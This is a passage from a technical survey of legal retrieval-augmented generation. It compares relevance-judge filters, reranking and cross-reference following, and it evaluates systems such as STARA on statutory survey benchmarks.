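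Butler and Butler founded Isaacus, the company that makes the winning embedding model and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have published the data and code. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own, and the Butlers' internal review put the accuracy of its grading at 99%. It is plausible that better search yields more correct answers, and the reported effect is large, but someone without a stake in the product ranking needs to confirm it.

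Each question was designed to need a single passage, so the test reveals little about provisions that have to be read together, which are common in statutes.

### The governing section without its definition or exception

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) studies this problem in South Korean fire-safety law, where an act sets general duties while decrees, rules and technical standards fill in the details. As a result, the provision that resembles a question often doesn't settle it.

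One real question was about a building's 1,015-square-meter second floor, which had an open-air corridor along one side. The owner asked whether the corridor counts when deciding if the floor is "windowless", a status that triggers requirements for equipment such as sprinklers. Under the fire-safety decree, a floor is windowless if its qualifying openings cover no more than one-thirtieth of the floor area. The decree refers to Article 119 of a separate decree on buildings for how to measure that area. Under Article 119, the area is measured to the centerlines of walls and columns.

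Whether the corridor counts toward floor area can decide whether a floor is windowless. Suppose a floor has 30 square meters of qualifying openings and measures 1,015 square meters with the corridor and 850 without it. With the corridor, one-thirtieth of the area is 33.8 square meters, which is more than the openings provide, so the floor is windowless. Without the corridor, one-thirtieth is 28.3 square meters, so the floor is not windowless. A system that retrieves only the fire-safety decree can quote the governing section accurately but has no basis for choosing between the two measurements.

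To test whether models detect a missing provision, Chae and colleagues used GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions from pairs of provisions in which one refers to the other. They removed questions that the first provision alone could answer, which left 3,395. With both provisions, the five models chose the right answer 79% to 86% of the time. When the models had only the first provision, the right choice was "cannot be answered with the given information". GPT-4o failed to choose it in 28% of cases, and the other four models in 46% to 57%.

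Some of these failures are correct statements of law. The models could answer 56% to 67% of the questions from memory, and a correct answer still counted as a failure when the second provision was missing. The rates measure how often a model answered when the provision was missing, despite an instruction to rely only on the text. Even a correct answer from memory may cite a provision that does not support it.

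After Chae and colleagues trained two models further on legal text, the models did better when given both provisions but were worse at recognizing that one was missing.

The researchers also collected 876 real questions with official answers from the national fire agency. As graded by a language model, GPT-4o answered 24.5% correctly when given no documents, 44.0% with the top five search results and 59.0% with the documents the agency had relied on. The researchers attribute the 15-point gap between the last two scores to noisy retrieval. Missing documents probably explain much of it, because the same search found only 54% of the needed documents even in its first ten results.

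One remedy is to follow the references. Chae and colleagues take the first 15 results, look up the provisions they cite, and raise the scores of those provisions:

New score = *S* + 0.3 × *B* × (1 − *S*)

*S* is the provision's similarity to the question, and *B* is a bonus based on the results that cite the provision. The bonus is smaller when the citing provision refers to many others, or when many provisions cite the same one. A bonus of 0.5 raises a score of 0.4 to 0.49 but a score of 0.9 only to 0.915, so the formula mainly helps provisions that do not resemble the question.

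The share of needed documents that appeared in the first ten results rose modestly, from 48.7% to 53.3% with one embedding model and from 53.8% to 54.7% with another, so close to half were still missing.

### Whether newer models ignore irrelevant text

Many of the losses above come from small or older models, and a stronger generator might ignore irrelevant sections without a filter. *IRB* (2026), a test of factual accuracy, partly supports this. Frontier models often recognized irrelevant text and declined to answer, so failed searches led to more refusals rather than more false statements. Models that reason before answering were the most reliable.

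Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when the right document is present. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked models 270 questions about long documents and added either similar documents or unrelated ones of about the same length. GPT-5 mini answered 76.3% correctly with the right document alone, 74.8% with four unrelated documents added and 70.7% with four similar ones. Grok 4.3's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 68.2% with four similar documents, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's barely changed. They ran each condition once and matched the lengths only approximately, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

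The strongest models in these studies appear in *VELD-QA* by Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), a test on charts, tables and page layouts in PDF files. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of its nine models:

| Model | Only the needed pages | Whole document | Three retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 79.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
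| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 56.0% | 59.4% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9% | 53.2% | 66.4% |

The two strongest models did better with the whole document than with three retrieved pages. When the search found every needed page, their accuracy was only slightly lower than when they received those pages alone, but it fell much more when the search missed one. The Gemini 2.5 models, however, lost accuracy even when all the needed pages were present, and they often cited the correct page but read the wrong value from it.

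The whole-document results only partly test whether the model can ignore irrelevant text, because for files of more than eight pages, Sourati and colleagues had it read the pages in batches and then combine its findings, which is a kind of filtering. The averages also understate how much failed searches hurt answers in long documents, because the questions about charts came from single-page files, where the search could not miss anything.

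The objection is largely right about plainly irrelevant text, at least for the strongest models. It is less certain for statutes, where a distractor may differ from the governing section only in the type of party it covers or the date it took effect. Neither MUDDLE nor VELD-QA tests this. MisleadQA comes closest, but it used only small models.

### Which failures a filter can repair

A filter helps most directly when the retriever returns the governing section along with distracting ones, because removing the distractors leaves the generator with the right text. The filter can recover at most the accuracy lost to distractors, and wrongly rejecting the governing section can cancel that gain. Suppose a generator answers 80% of questions correctly with the governing section alone, 77% with distractors beside it, and 20% without the governing section. A filter that removes every distractor but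 also discards the governing section in 5% of questions gives 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%, the same accuracy as with no filter.

When the governing section is absent, a filter can only remove similar sections that the generator might otherwise cite and misapply. If no sections remain, the system has a reason to search again or abstain. This may be the stronger reason to use a filter with a capable generator, because irrelevant sections reduce its accuracy only slightly, but it still needs the missing section. The filter helps here only if the judge rejects sections that closely resemble the governing one, which are the irrelevant sections it is most likely to accept.

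A filter does not help when the governing section is retrieved without its definition or exception. The judge would be right to keep the section, but the answer could still be wrong. Filtering can also cause this problem by removing a definition that was retrieved. For example, the definition in Article 119 of the building decree does not mention fire safety or windowless floors, so a judge that reads each section alone could reasonably discard it, unless the system has already attached definitions to the sections that depend on them.

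## How a second model call screens retrieved sections

A relevance judge is usually an ordinary language model with a short prompt. The system fills in the prompt for each retrieved section, sends it to the model, and keeps or discards the section based on the reply. The prompt is the model's only source of information about the case, so the judge's accuracy depends heavily on what the designer includes and how they word the question.

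### From a prompt to a decision

The prompt contains the user's question, the text of the section, and the name of the law it comes from. The name matters because a provision that sets a 30-day limit often doesn't repeat what kind of dispute it covers. The prompt also tells the model what to decide and which replies it may give, often "Yes" or "No". Software reads the reply and turns it into a decision.

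Models don't always give one of the permitted replies. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, collected 90 prompts for judging relevance from 15 researchers and 15 language models. Some prompts produced whole sentences, such as "The passage is relevant, so the answer is: 1", instead of a single digit. A filter therefore needs a rule for replies the software can't parse. Keeping the section in such cases may reduce precision somewhat, but discarding it could remove the governing section.

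Let Rₖ(q) be the k sections that the retriever returns for question q, and let J(q, s) be 1 if the judge accepts section s and 0 if it rejects it. The filter is then:

F(q) = {s ∈ Rₖ(q) : J(q, s) = 1}

The generator receives every retrieved section that the judge accepts, which may be all of them or none. The decision on each section depends only on that section and the question, not on the other sections.

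A judge can also return a grade. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) defines graded judgment as a function G(q, s) that gives each question and document a whole number, from 0 for no relevance up to a highest grade. The designer chooses a threshold t, and the filter becomes:

Fₜ(q) = {s ∈ Rₖ(q) : G(q, s) ≥ t}

Arabzadeh and Clarke treated grades 2 and 3 as relevant on the common scale from 0 to 3, which is a threshold of t = 2. Raising t to 3 can only remove sections, so recall falls or stays the same, while precision usually rises.

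The model's internal scores allow finer grades. Before it produces a token, a language model gives every candidate token a number called a logit. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, describe their entry in COLIEE, an annual competition in legal retrieval and reasoning. To rank court decisions, they used a model that compares the logits of "yes" and "no":

Score = exp(yes logit) / (exp(yes logit) + exp(no logit))

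With logits of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no", the score is 0.73. The filter would keep the document at a threshold of 0.5 but discard it at 0.8. The designer can make the filter stricter by raising the threshold, without rewriting the prompt.

### "Is this on topic?" and "Does this apply to these facts?"

Van Opijnen and Santos, in *On the Concept of Relevance in Legal Information Retrieval*, distinguish topical relevance, which is whether a document is about the subject of the request, from situational relevance, which is whether it helps with the user's actual task or problem. A judge's prompt can ask about either. Suppose that the retriever returns five provisions for the Veterans Affairs appeal. A judge that made no mistakes would decide as follows:

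| Provision | "Is this on topic?" | "Does this apply to these facts?" |
|---|---|---|
| § 2107(a), 30 days in civil cases | Keep | Discard |
| § 2107(b), 60 days if a US agency is a party | Keep | Keep |
| Rule 4(a)(4), motions that restart the time to appeal | Keep | Depends on whether the person filed such a motion |
| Deadline for criminal appeals | Probably keep | Discard |
| Procedure for claiming veterans' benefits | Discard | Discard |

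The topical question removes only the provision on benefits. It leaves both the 30-day and the 60-day rule in the prompt, so only the question about the facts can prevent the misapplied citation.

That question is also harder to answer, because a judge that reads § 2107(a) alone must already know subsection (b). If it discards (a), it also removes wording that (b) depends on. Judging § 2107 as a whole avoids both problems. Rule 4(a)(4) raises another difficulty, because its relevance depends on whether a motion was filed, and the person hasn't mentioned one. A third permitted reply, such as "depends on a missing fact", would let the system keep the rule and ask about a motion.

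A prompt can also break the question about the facts into steps. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025) does this for criminal law in a single call. The model checks whether the facts fall within the article's scope, then whether they involve conduct that the article prohibits, requires or permits, and finally whether that conduct meets the article's specific requirements.

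Some filters set a narrower test. In *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the model labels a text "useful" only if it contains a clear and unambiguous answer to the question. This test suits encyclopedia passages better than statutes, because it would probably reject most definitions, such as the Korean rule on measuring floor area.

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) describes an early filter that lost useful passages because its test was too strict. The system wrote one answer with the retrieved passage and one from memory. A small model with 407 million parameters then estimated the probability that the passage supported the first answer. The system used the first answer if the probability was at least 0.5, and the answer from memory otherwise. When the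 question was who plays Jason in the television series *General Hospital*, the search returned a passage about an actor named Jason who plays a different character. The passage misled the generator, although it could answer correctly from memory.

Random passages lowered accuracy by more than ten points on average across five sets of general-knowledge questions. The filter largely prevented this loss, but it also reduced the benefit when retrieval helped. Yoran and colleagues examined cases where the filter's score was low even though retrieval had led to a correct answer. In about half of them, the passage did support the answer and the small model was wrong. In many of the others, the generator had combined the passage with its own knowledge, so the passage alone did not prove the answer. A definition or an exception in a statute likewise rarely proves an answer by itself.

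*Beyond Relevance* (2026) defines the usefulness of retrieved text as how much it improves the generated answer. This definition is the closest to a filter's purpose, but a judge that runs before the generator can only predict the improvement.

### Single sections, batches and rankings

With a batch prompt, the judge receives all the retrieved sections at once and selects which to keep. It can then detect that § 2107(b) displaces § 2107(a), which it can't do when it reads each section alone. In *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried both batch and individual prompts on Canadian case law, where the task was to find the paragraph of an earlier case that supports a new decision.

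Scoring 20 paragraphs separately and applying a threshold gave 26.5% precision and 29.3% recall. Putting the 20 paragraphs into one prompt for a larger model raised precision to 29.8% and lowered recall to 27.6%. When two models each read 35 paragraphs and the system generally kept only those both chose, precision reached 37.9% at the same recall. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models reading several paragraphs together. However, the batch prompt also told the models to choose one paragraph, or two at most, which by itself tends to raise precision and limit recall.

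Reranking orders the retrieved sections by relevance, usually with a model that reads the question and each section together, and passes on a fixed number. The pipeline in *Legal-DC* (2026), for example, reduces 20 pieces of text to five and prompts the generator to select the relevant ones before answering. A reranker can move the governing section to the top, but it passes on the same number even if none is relevant, so its output doesn't show that the search has failed, whereas an empty filter result does.

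Some systems combine the methods. In *LegalMALR*, one call reads the whole list of candidate statutes with their scores, selects a fixed number, and checks that the selected statutes together cover the question. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, trained a small model to select statutes for drafting Chinese criminal judgments. They rewarded correct selections and penalized long lists, tuning the penalty so that the model would discard neither too many statutes nor too few. If the model selects too few, the system adds the next ones from the reranker. The system also merges the selection with ordinary search results, so a statute the model rejected can return.

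With this system, 78% of the needed sources were among the first five results, compared with 55% for the best earlier retriever. The system also wrote several search queries for each case, so the gain doesn't measure the selection step alone.

Results from COLIEE 2026 suggest that a capable generator may need a filter more for its citations than for its answers. The task was to answer yes-or-no questions about the Japanese Civil Code and list the supporting articles. The best run by Ngo and colleagues reranked 20 articles and answered 78 of 82 questions correctly, while another team, JNLP, answered 74 correctly. Both found every needed article, but on F2, which combines precision and recall and gives recall more weight, Ngo and colleagues scored 0.22 and JNLP scored 0.78. With full recall, those scores imply precision of roughly 5% and 41%, so about 19 of every 20 articles that Ngo and colleagues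 listed as support were real provisions that the answer didn't need.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that a separate filtering step should come before the answer. They also credit reranking with the lead over their other two runs, which answered 73 questions correctly, but those runs also used a different generator.

### The CCIR Cup system

*The 3rd Place Solution of CCIR CUP 2025* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that filters twice and then reranks. The competition's task was to answer questions in legal consultations, using 212 Chinese laws with 17,229 articles. Each question had 1.09 relevant articles on average.

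These statistics closely match those of the benchmark in *LexRAG* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2025), so the competition probably used the same data. Legal experts wrote the benchmark's answers and marked the articles that supported them. An article that applied but was not cited by the expert would count as irrelevant.

In the paper's running example, a user has an expired health certificate and faces a fine of 10,000 yuan. The user has since applied for a new certificate and submitted a medical report, and asks whether this can reduce the penalty. The system takes six steps:

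| Step | Model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Qwen3-235B | Turns the conversation into one search query with three to five legal terms |
| Screening laws | Qwen3-14B | Reads the query and the name of a law, and decides whether the question may involve that area |
| Searching | Qwen3-Embedding-8B and BM25 | Finds up to 50 articles per law by meaning and up to 1,000 in the whole collection by keyword |
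| Screening articles | Qwen3-14B | Reads each of the top 500 articles with the name of its law |
| Reranking | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Keeps the five best articles |
| Answering | Qwen3-235B | Writes the answer from the conversation and the five articles |

Screening the laws removed 73% of the irrelevant ones and kept 96% of the relevant ones. If one law is relevant to a question, about 57 of the other 211 remain, so this step mainly reduces the work for later steps. It can also cause errors that later steps can't correct, because discarding a law by name can remove the governing article before any model has read it.

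In the printed example, both screens use the rewritten query, which leaves out the expired certificate and the size of the fine. That probably does no harm here, but in the Veterans Affairs appeal, a rewrite that dropped the opponent's name would make it impossible to choose between 30 and 60 days. A judge that has to apply the law to the facts should therefore also receive the original question.

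The reranker also limits what filtering can achieve. The generator receives five articles unless the filter leaves fewer. Each question has only 1.09 relevant articles on average, so about four of the five are articles the experts did not cite.

Li, Fang and colleagues added the components one at a time. The basic system scored 30.74 out of 100. Rewriting raised the score to 31.66, reranking to 33.60, keyword search to 35.57 and filtering to 36.89. Filtering contributed 1.32 of the 6.15 points gained. The researchers did not test the two screens separately.

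The competition computed the score as:

Score = 50 × NDCG@5 + 25 × BERT-F1 + 25 × keyword accuracy

NDCG@5 is higher when relevant articles are near the top of the first five results. BERT-F1 measures how similar the generated answer is in meaning to an expert's answer, and keyword accuracy is the share of the expert's key terms that appear in the generated answer. Better ranking alone could explain the gain from filtering, since a rise of 0.026 in NDCG@5 adds 1.32 points to the score. No part of the score counts false citations. An answer could cite an extra article that doesn't apply and lose very few points, so the result doesn't show that filtering reduced invented or misapplied citations.

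### Why the wording needs testing

The printed prompt for screening articles appears to contain a contradiction. Under the prompt, the model should reply "Yes" if a provision is "impossible to be used as the key basis" for an answer. In the printed example, the model replies "Yes" for Article 32 of China's Law on Administrative Penalties, which lists circumstances that call for a lighter penalty. That reply would mean that the article could not be the key basis for the answer, yet the system then cites it in its answer.

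The English version may mistranslate a working Chinese prompt. Alternatively, the software may keep articles marked "Yes", while the model answers as if the word "impossible" were absent. The score rose, so the filter must have kept mostly the right articles. But if the software keeps articles marked "Yes", a model that followed the instruction more literally would cause it to keep irrelevant articles and discard useful ones. Testing the filter on a few question-and-article pairs with known answers would reveal this problem.

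Less obvious changes in wording can also matter. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had eight models grade 3,498 pairs of search queries and passages from 0 to 3. They kept the grading criteria the same and varied only how politely the rest of the prompt addressed the model. They measured agreement with human grades using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

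Most models' grading changed little with the tone of the prompt. With neutral wording, DeepSeek V4 Flash graded 0.54 points higher than humans on average. Both very rude and very polite wording made it stricter, and its kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.48. One very polite version of the prompt cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, but two other equally polite versions did not.

Zhang and Li conclude that tone mainly changes how strict a model is, rather than how well it tells relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The order of the passages changed less than the grades. A filter with a fixed threshold is therefore probably more sensitive to wording than a reranker that keeps a fixed number of sections. This also means designers should test the prompt and threshold together, and again whenever they change the model. The rude prompts also told the models not to explain themselves, so tone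 was not the only difference.

Expertise in search doesn't guarantee a good prompt. The researchers who wrote prompts for Arabzadeh and Clarke had all published in the field, but for yes-or-no judgments by GPT-4o, their prompts gave an average kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.43 for prompts written by language models. The researchers' prompts also gave far more varied results.

### What filtering gains and loses

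To illustrate the trade-off with assumed numbers, suppose that each question has one governing section and that the retriever returns ten sections, which include the governing one 85% of the time. The judge keeps the governing section 90% of the time and each other section 20% of the time.

For 1,000 questions, the retriever returns 10,000 sections, of which 850, or 8.5%, are governing. The judge keeps 765 of these and 1,830 of the 9,150 other sections. Governing sections then make up about 29% of what the generator receives, but the chance that the governing section reaches the generator falls from 85% to 76.5%.

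A different threshold shifts this balance. The table adds a lenient and a strict setting, also with assumed rates:

| Setting | Keeps governing section | Keeps each other section | Sections per question | Governing share | Governing section reaches generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 8.5% | 85.0% |
| Lenient | 97% | 40% | 4.5 | 18% | 82.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 20% | 2.6 | 29% | 76.5% |
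| Strict | 75% | 8% | 1.4 | 47% | 63.8% |

With the strict setting, nearly half of the sections supplied to the generator are governing ones, but the governing section is missing for more than a third of the questions. Ngo and colleagues had a similar result on case law. One of their runs, which used a model to check whether each candidate paragraph supported a decision, had the highest precision in the competition (76%) but a recall of only 25%. They attribute the low recall partly to overly strict judgments and partly to the keyword search that came before.

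Strictness does help when none of the ten sections governs the question and the filter should reject them all. If the judge's mistakes were independent, the middle setting would reject all ten in only 11% of these cases (0.8 to the tenth power), and the strict setting in 43%. In the remaining cases, the generator would receive at least one section that doesn't govern the question.

If accuracy is 80% with the governing section alone and 20% without it, as assumed earlier, discarding a retrieved governing section 10% of the time lowers accuracy by six percentage points. The middle setting therefore raises accuracy on these questions only if the irrelevant sections would have lowered it by more than that, as most hard distractors did in the tests by Amiraz and colleagues.

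A designer can also recover the lost recall by retrieving more sections. Suppose that retrieving 30 sections raises the chance of finding the governing one to 95%. With the middle setting, the governing section then reaches the generator 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than with ten unfiltered sections, and the generator reads fewer than seven sections on average. However, the judge has to read 30 sections instead of ten.

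### Cost and delay

Judging each section in a separate call repeats the instructions and the question every time. If these take 200 tokens and each section takes 500, judging ten sections uses 7,000 input tokens in separate calls and 5,200 in a single batch prompt. Many systems can store the computation for the shared part of the prompts, which reduces the difference if the section comes last in each prompt.

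Filtering also shortens the generator's prompt. In the middle setting above, the generator reads about 2.6 sections instead of ten, which saves 3,700 tokens. Counting only input tokens, the filter saves money if the judge's price per token is less than about half the generator's.

The CCIR Cup system makes far more calls, up to 712 per question before reranking, to screen 212 laws and 500 articles. Even at 300 tokens per call, this is more than 200,000 tokens. A system called STARA goes further and screens an entire legal code.

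The generator can't start until the judge has finished, so the delay depends on how many calls run at once. If each call takes half a second, ten calls take five seconds in sequence but little more than half a second in parallel. With 50 calls running at a time, 712 calls would take about seven and a half seconds. Short replies also save time, which may be why Li, Fang and colleagues allow only "Yes" or "No" and forbid any analysis. The step-by-step check of the facts takes longer because it needs a longer reply.

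The usual way to reduce this overhead is to use a smaller model as the judge. Li, Fang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter generator. The judge needs much less memory, but it uses only about a third less computation per token, because the generator uses just 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

Smaller judges can come close to larger ones if the prompt suits them. In the study by Arabzadeh and Clarke, Mistral 7B's yes-or-no judgments reached an average kappa of 0.41 with prompts written by language models, nearly as high as GPT-4o's 0.43, while the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2 reached 0.30. The models were judging web passages, and deciding whether a statute applies to a set of facts is harder.

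## Screening an entire legal code, as the STARA system does

A relevance judge that reads only the retriever's results can't recover a section that the search missed. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues largely avoid this problem in *What Is the Law?* (2025). Their Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a Stanford University system, has a language model classify thousands of provisions or, if the user wishes, an entire legal code.

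STARA compiles statutory surveys, which are lists of every provision on a given issue. In 1982, the US Justice Department tried to count the federal crimes, but after two years its lawyers could only estimate that there were about 3,000. A search that returns the ten best sections can't answer a question like this, because the correct answer contains many hundreds of provisions.

An ordinary filter selects from the *k* sections that the retriever returns. STARA selects from the whole code:

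S(q) = {s ∈ C : K(q, s) = 1 and J(q, s) = 1}

C is the set of all provisions in the code, K(q, s) is 1 if provision s passes a broad keyword filter for question q, and J(q, s) is 1 if the judge accepts it. There is no top-*k* cutoff, so a provision doesn't have to outrank others to reach the judge. If the user sets the keyword filter to let everything through, the system can miss a relevant provision only if the judge wrongly rejects it.

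### Restoring the context of each provision

STARA first divides a code into its smallest numbered units, which can be deeply nested. For example, 8 U.S.C. § 1154, a section of immigration law, has eight levels of subdivision. The system then merges small units and splits large ones into pieces of about 1,000 words. In the researchers' trials, pieces under 100 words often lacked context, and the model was less reliable on pieces over 2,000 words.

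Dividing a statute this finely produces fragments. Paragraph (2) of § 2107(b), for instance, consists of the words "a United States agency", which mean nothing without the opening clause that sets the 60-day period. STARA therefore records where each unit sits in the hierarchy and adds up to four kinds of context to each piece:

- the citation and the headings above it, such as the title, chapter and section
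- definitions of the terms it uses, including definitions from distant sections
- the opening clause, if the piece is an item in a list
- later text that changes its meaning, such as a proviso, a clause that limits or qualifies a rule

One of the paper's examples is 22 U.S.C. § 9682(a)(1)(C), which refers to efficiencies or cost savings from transferring agencies "to the Corporation". An ordinary retrieval system supplied the neighboring paragraphs, which don't explain what the Corporation is or why the savings matter. STARA added the definition of the Corporation, a federal development finance corporation, and the opening clause, which requires the president to send Congress a reorganization plan covering the listed points. A judge needs that clause to tell that the fragment belongs to a report to Congress.

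Definitions are harder to attach because the system has to work out where each one applies. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41", so STARA links those definitions to the provisions in that chapter. The same approach could keep an LLM judge from discarding the floor-area rule in the Korean question about windowless floors.

This works only if the software recognizes the definition and its scope. *Transformer-Based Extraction of Statutory Definitions from the U.S. Code* (2025) reports difficulty with definitions that lack the usual wording and with scope references to distant sections. Its method also doesn't fully track amendments and effective dates, so a system using it could attach a definition that wasn't in force on the relevant date.

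*LabourCrew* (2026) describes a labor law system whose parser always makes a proviso a separate piece and stores a link to the rule it qualifies. This keeps each piece short, but the system has to follow the link before it judges the rule. STARA instead gives the judge the rule and its qualifying text together.

### From a question to a list of provisions

The user describes which provisions are relevant and can add examples of relevant and irrelevant ones. A language model turns this description into a multi-step rubric. When San Francisco surveyed its commissions, city officials wanted to find every board, committee, task force or similar body, permanent or temporary, except the Board of Supervisors and its committees. A rubric for this task has to separate provisions that establish a body from the many that only mention one, then apply the exclusions.

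A model also proposes the keyword filter, which usually leaves several thousand candidates. The user can change or remove the filter. Surani and colleagues tried searching by meaning at this stage, but it missed many of the less typical provisions.

The judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, then reads each candidate with its added context. It decides whether the provision meets the rubric, gives its reasons, and extracts any details the user asked for, such as the penalty for a crime. The user can mark results as right or wrong and run the search again with those results as examples.

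Each result STARA accepts starts from a provision in the code, which makes invented citations much less likely. By contrast, when Surani and colleagues asked Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys for all federal crimes, it returned 121 provisions that do not exist, more than half of its results according to Stanford RegLab, the group behind STARA. STARA's judge can still misread a real provision, so the design does much less to prevent misapplied citations.

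### Results on three surveys

Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three tasks for which people had already compiled lists:

| Survey | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

The STARA evaluation measured recall against the existing lists, after repealed provisions and mistakes were removed. It measured precision on a random sample of 50 accepted results from each survey, so a precision of 98% means one error in 50, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 89%.

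The recall figures cover only provisions that someone had already found. The earlier list of federal crimes came from a search for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA also uses keywords. Both lists could therefore omit a crime with unusual wording, and the recall figures would not reflect the omission. Surani and colleagues acknowledge this.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, they added them one at a time on the federal crimes task:

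| Version | Precision | Recall | Details fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text and basic instructions | 58% | 99.0% | 28% |
| With rubric and examples | 76% | 98.7% | 32% |
| With opening clauses and later qualifying text | 96% | 98.4% | 70% |
| With headings, definitions and cross-references | 98% | 99.8% | 76% |

The last column is the share of 50 sampled provisions for which the model correctly extracted the prohibited conduct, the severity and the penalty.

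Recall was high from the start, probably because statutes that look criminal are easy to spot. Rejecting similar provisions, such as those that set civil penalties, was harder. Context therefore mainly reduced false acceptances, and most of that reduction came from the opening clauses and qualifying text.

The case for attaching definitions is weaker on this task. Adding them, the final step, raised precision by two points. However, Surani and colleagues' project page gives the full system's precision as 96%, which would mean no gain. Recall rose by 1.4 points, or about 20 of the 1,469 known provisions. Definitions may matter more in areas such as fire safety or unemployment insurance, where a defined term often decides the case.

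General research tools did far worse than STARA at listing federal crimes. STARA found 1,983 provisions. In the best of three runs, Google's Gemini Deep Research found 282 and OpenAI's Deep Research found 84. Both products gather and summarize a limited number of documents, so the comparison mainly shows that they are unsuited to compiling an exhaustive list.

### A test on unemployment insurance in 50 states

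LaborBench is a harder test because each state words similar rules differently. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) built it from a survey by the US Department of Labor, whose lawyers spend about six months compiling 200 pages of tables on state unemployment insurance law. One question is whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law.

Hariri and Ho first tested standard RAG, giving each of five models the five top-ranked sections. Accuracy averaged 66%, and the best combination of search method and model reached 72%. In 30 answers checked by hand, the search had found the right section 93% of the time, but the models cited it only 73% of the time, so choosing the right section was a bigger problem than finding it.

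Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, then ran STARA and two commercial survey tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions. Precision here is the share of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the system found:

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
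| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" 596 times, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. STARA's published scores and error counts imply that about 60% of the answers in the original key were "no". A system that always answered "no" would therefore have done about as well as either commercial tool.

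STARA appeared to give 181 false "yes" answers, but when the researchers checked the statutes, they found that 135 of these answers were right and the government's survey was wrong. For California, for example, the survey listed financial hardship as the only ground for waiving repayment of excess benefits, but the statute also allows waivers when recovery would be unfair or when an employer induced the overpayment.

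Some other corrections involved judgment. STARA found self-employment assistance, which lets people start a business while drawing benefits, in five states the survey had left out. Maryland and Vermont had active programs, California and Washington had laws authorizing one, and Minnesota had a program under another name that the researchers considered equivalent.

Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The published error counts imply slightly higher figures, about 85% before the correction and 93% after it, and Afane and colleagues do not explain the difference.

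### The errors that remained

Of the 46 "yes" answers that were still wrong, the researchers classed 44 as reasoning errors. In the other two, STARA cited a provision from the wrong state.

One reasoning error concerned whether a state may recover food stamp debts by deducting them from unemployment benefits. STARA answered "yes" for Michigan and cited § 421.11 of the state's compiled laws. That provision lets the unemployment agency share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp program, but it doesn't authorize deductions. The provision exists and involves both programs, so it would pass a check for existence or topical relevance.

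Wyoming's statute lets a commission define a different 12-month period for calculating benefits. STARA treated this as proof that the state offers an alternative to workers who don't qualify under the usual period, but the answer also depends on whether the commission had used that power.

Many of the other reasoning errors involved expired rules that remain printed in the code. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 1, 2000, and Indiana's contains one for claims filed before July 2012. STARA counted each as the state's method of calculating benefits, although its answers mentioned the cutoff dates. These errors were partly due to the rubric, because the question didn't specify whether expired rules should count. But an answer that cited either rule as current law to someone claiming benefits today would contain a misapplied citation. Filtering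 by the date of the code doesn't prevent this, because the current version still contains the expired rule.

STARA also missed 69 laws that the government had listed. Two questions accounted for 24 of the misses. One was whether people may look only for part-time work, and the other was whether a state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. Afane and colleagues attribute the misses largely to the keyword filter, which may have excluded provisions with unusual wording.

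The researchers' explanation is plausible but untested, because they do not report running the same questions without the filter. The printed filter for the nonprofit question includes "nonprofit", "religious", "charitable" and "educational", so it should have let most relevant provisions through. For that question, the judge may have caused more of the misses than the researchers suggest.

Other misses occurred because this test searched only statutes. In states including Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on part-time work is in regulations or agency policy.

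### How fair the comparison was

The researchers were not neutral, since some of them had helped build STARA. They also knew which system had produced STARA's disputed answers when they checked them. Others can check the published examples, which quote the statutes, but no independent group has yet repeated the full review.

Only STARA's score was fully corrected. For the commercial tools, the researchers checked the apparent false positives on three questions and found that 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were correct. Fully correcting the commercial tools' scores is unlikely to change the ranking. The 135 corrected answers make up 8% of the test, so applying them could raise Westlaw AI to at most about 66% and Lexis+ AI to at most about 72%. The commercial tools may have found other omissions that STARA missed, but each of those would also lower STARA's score.

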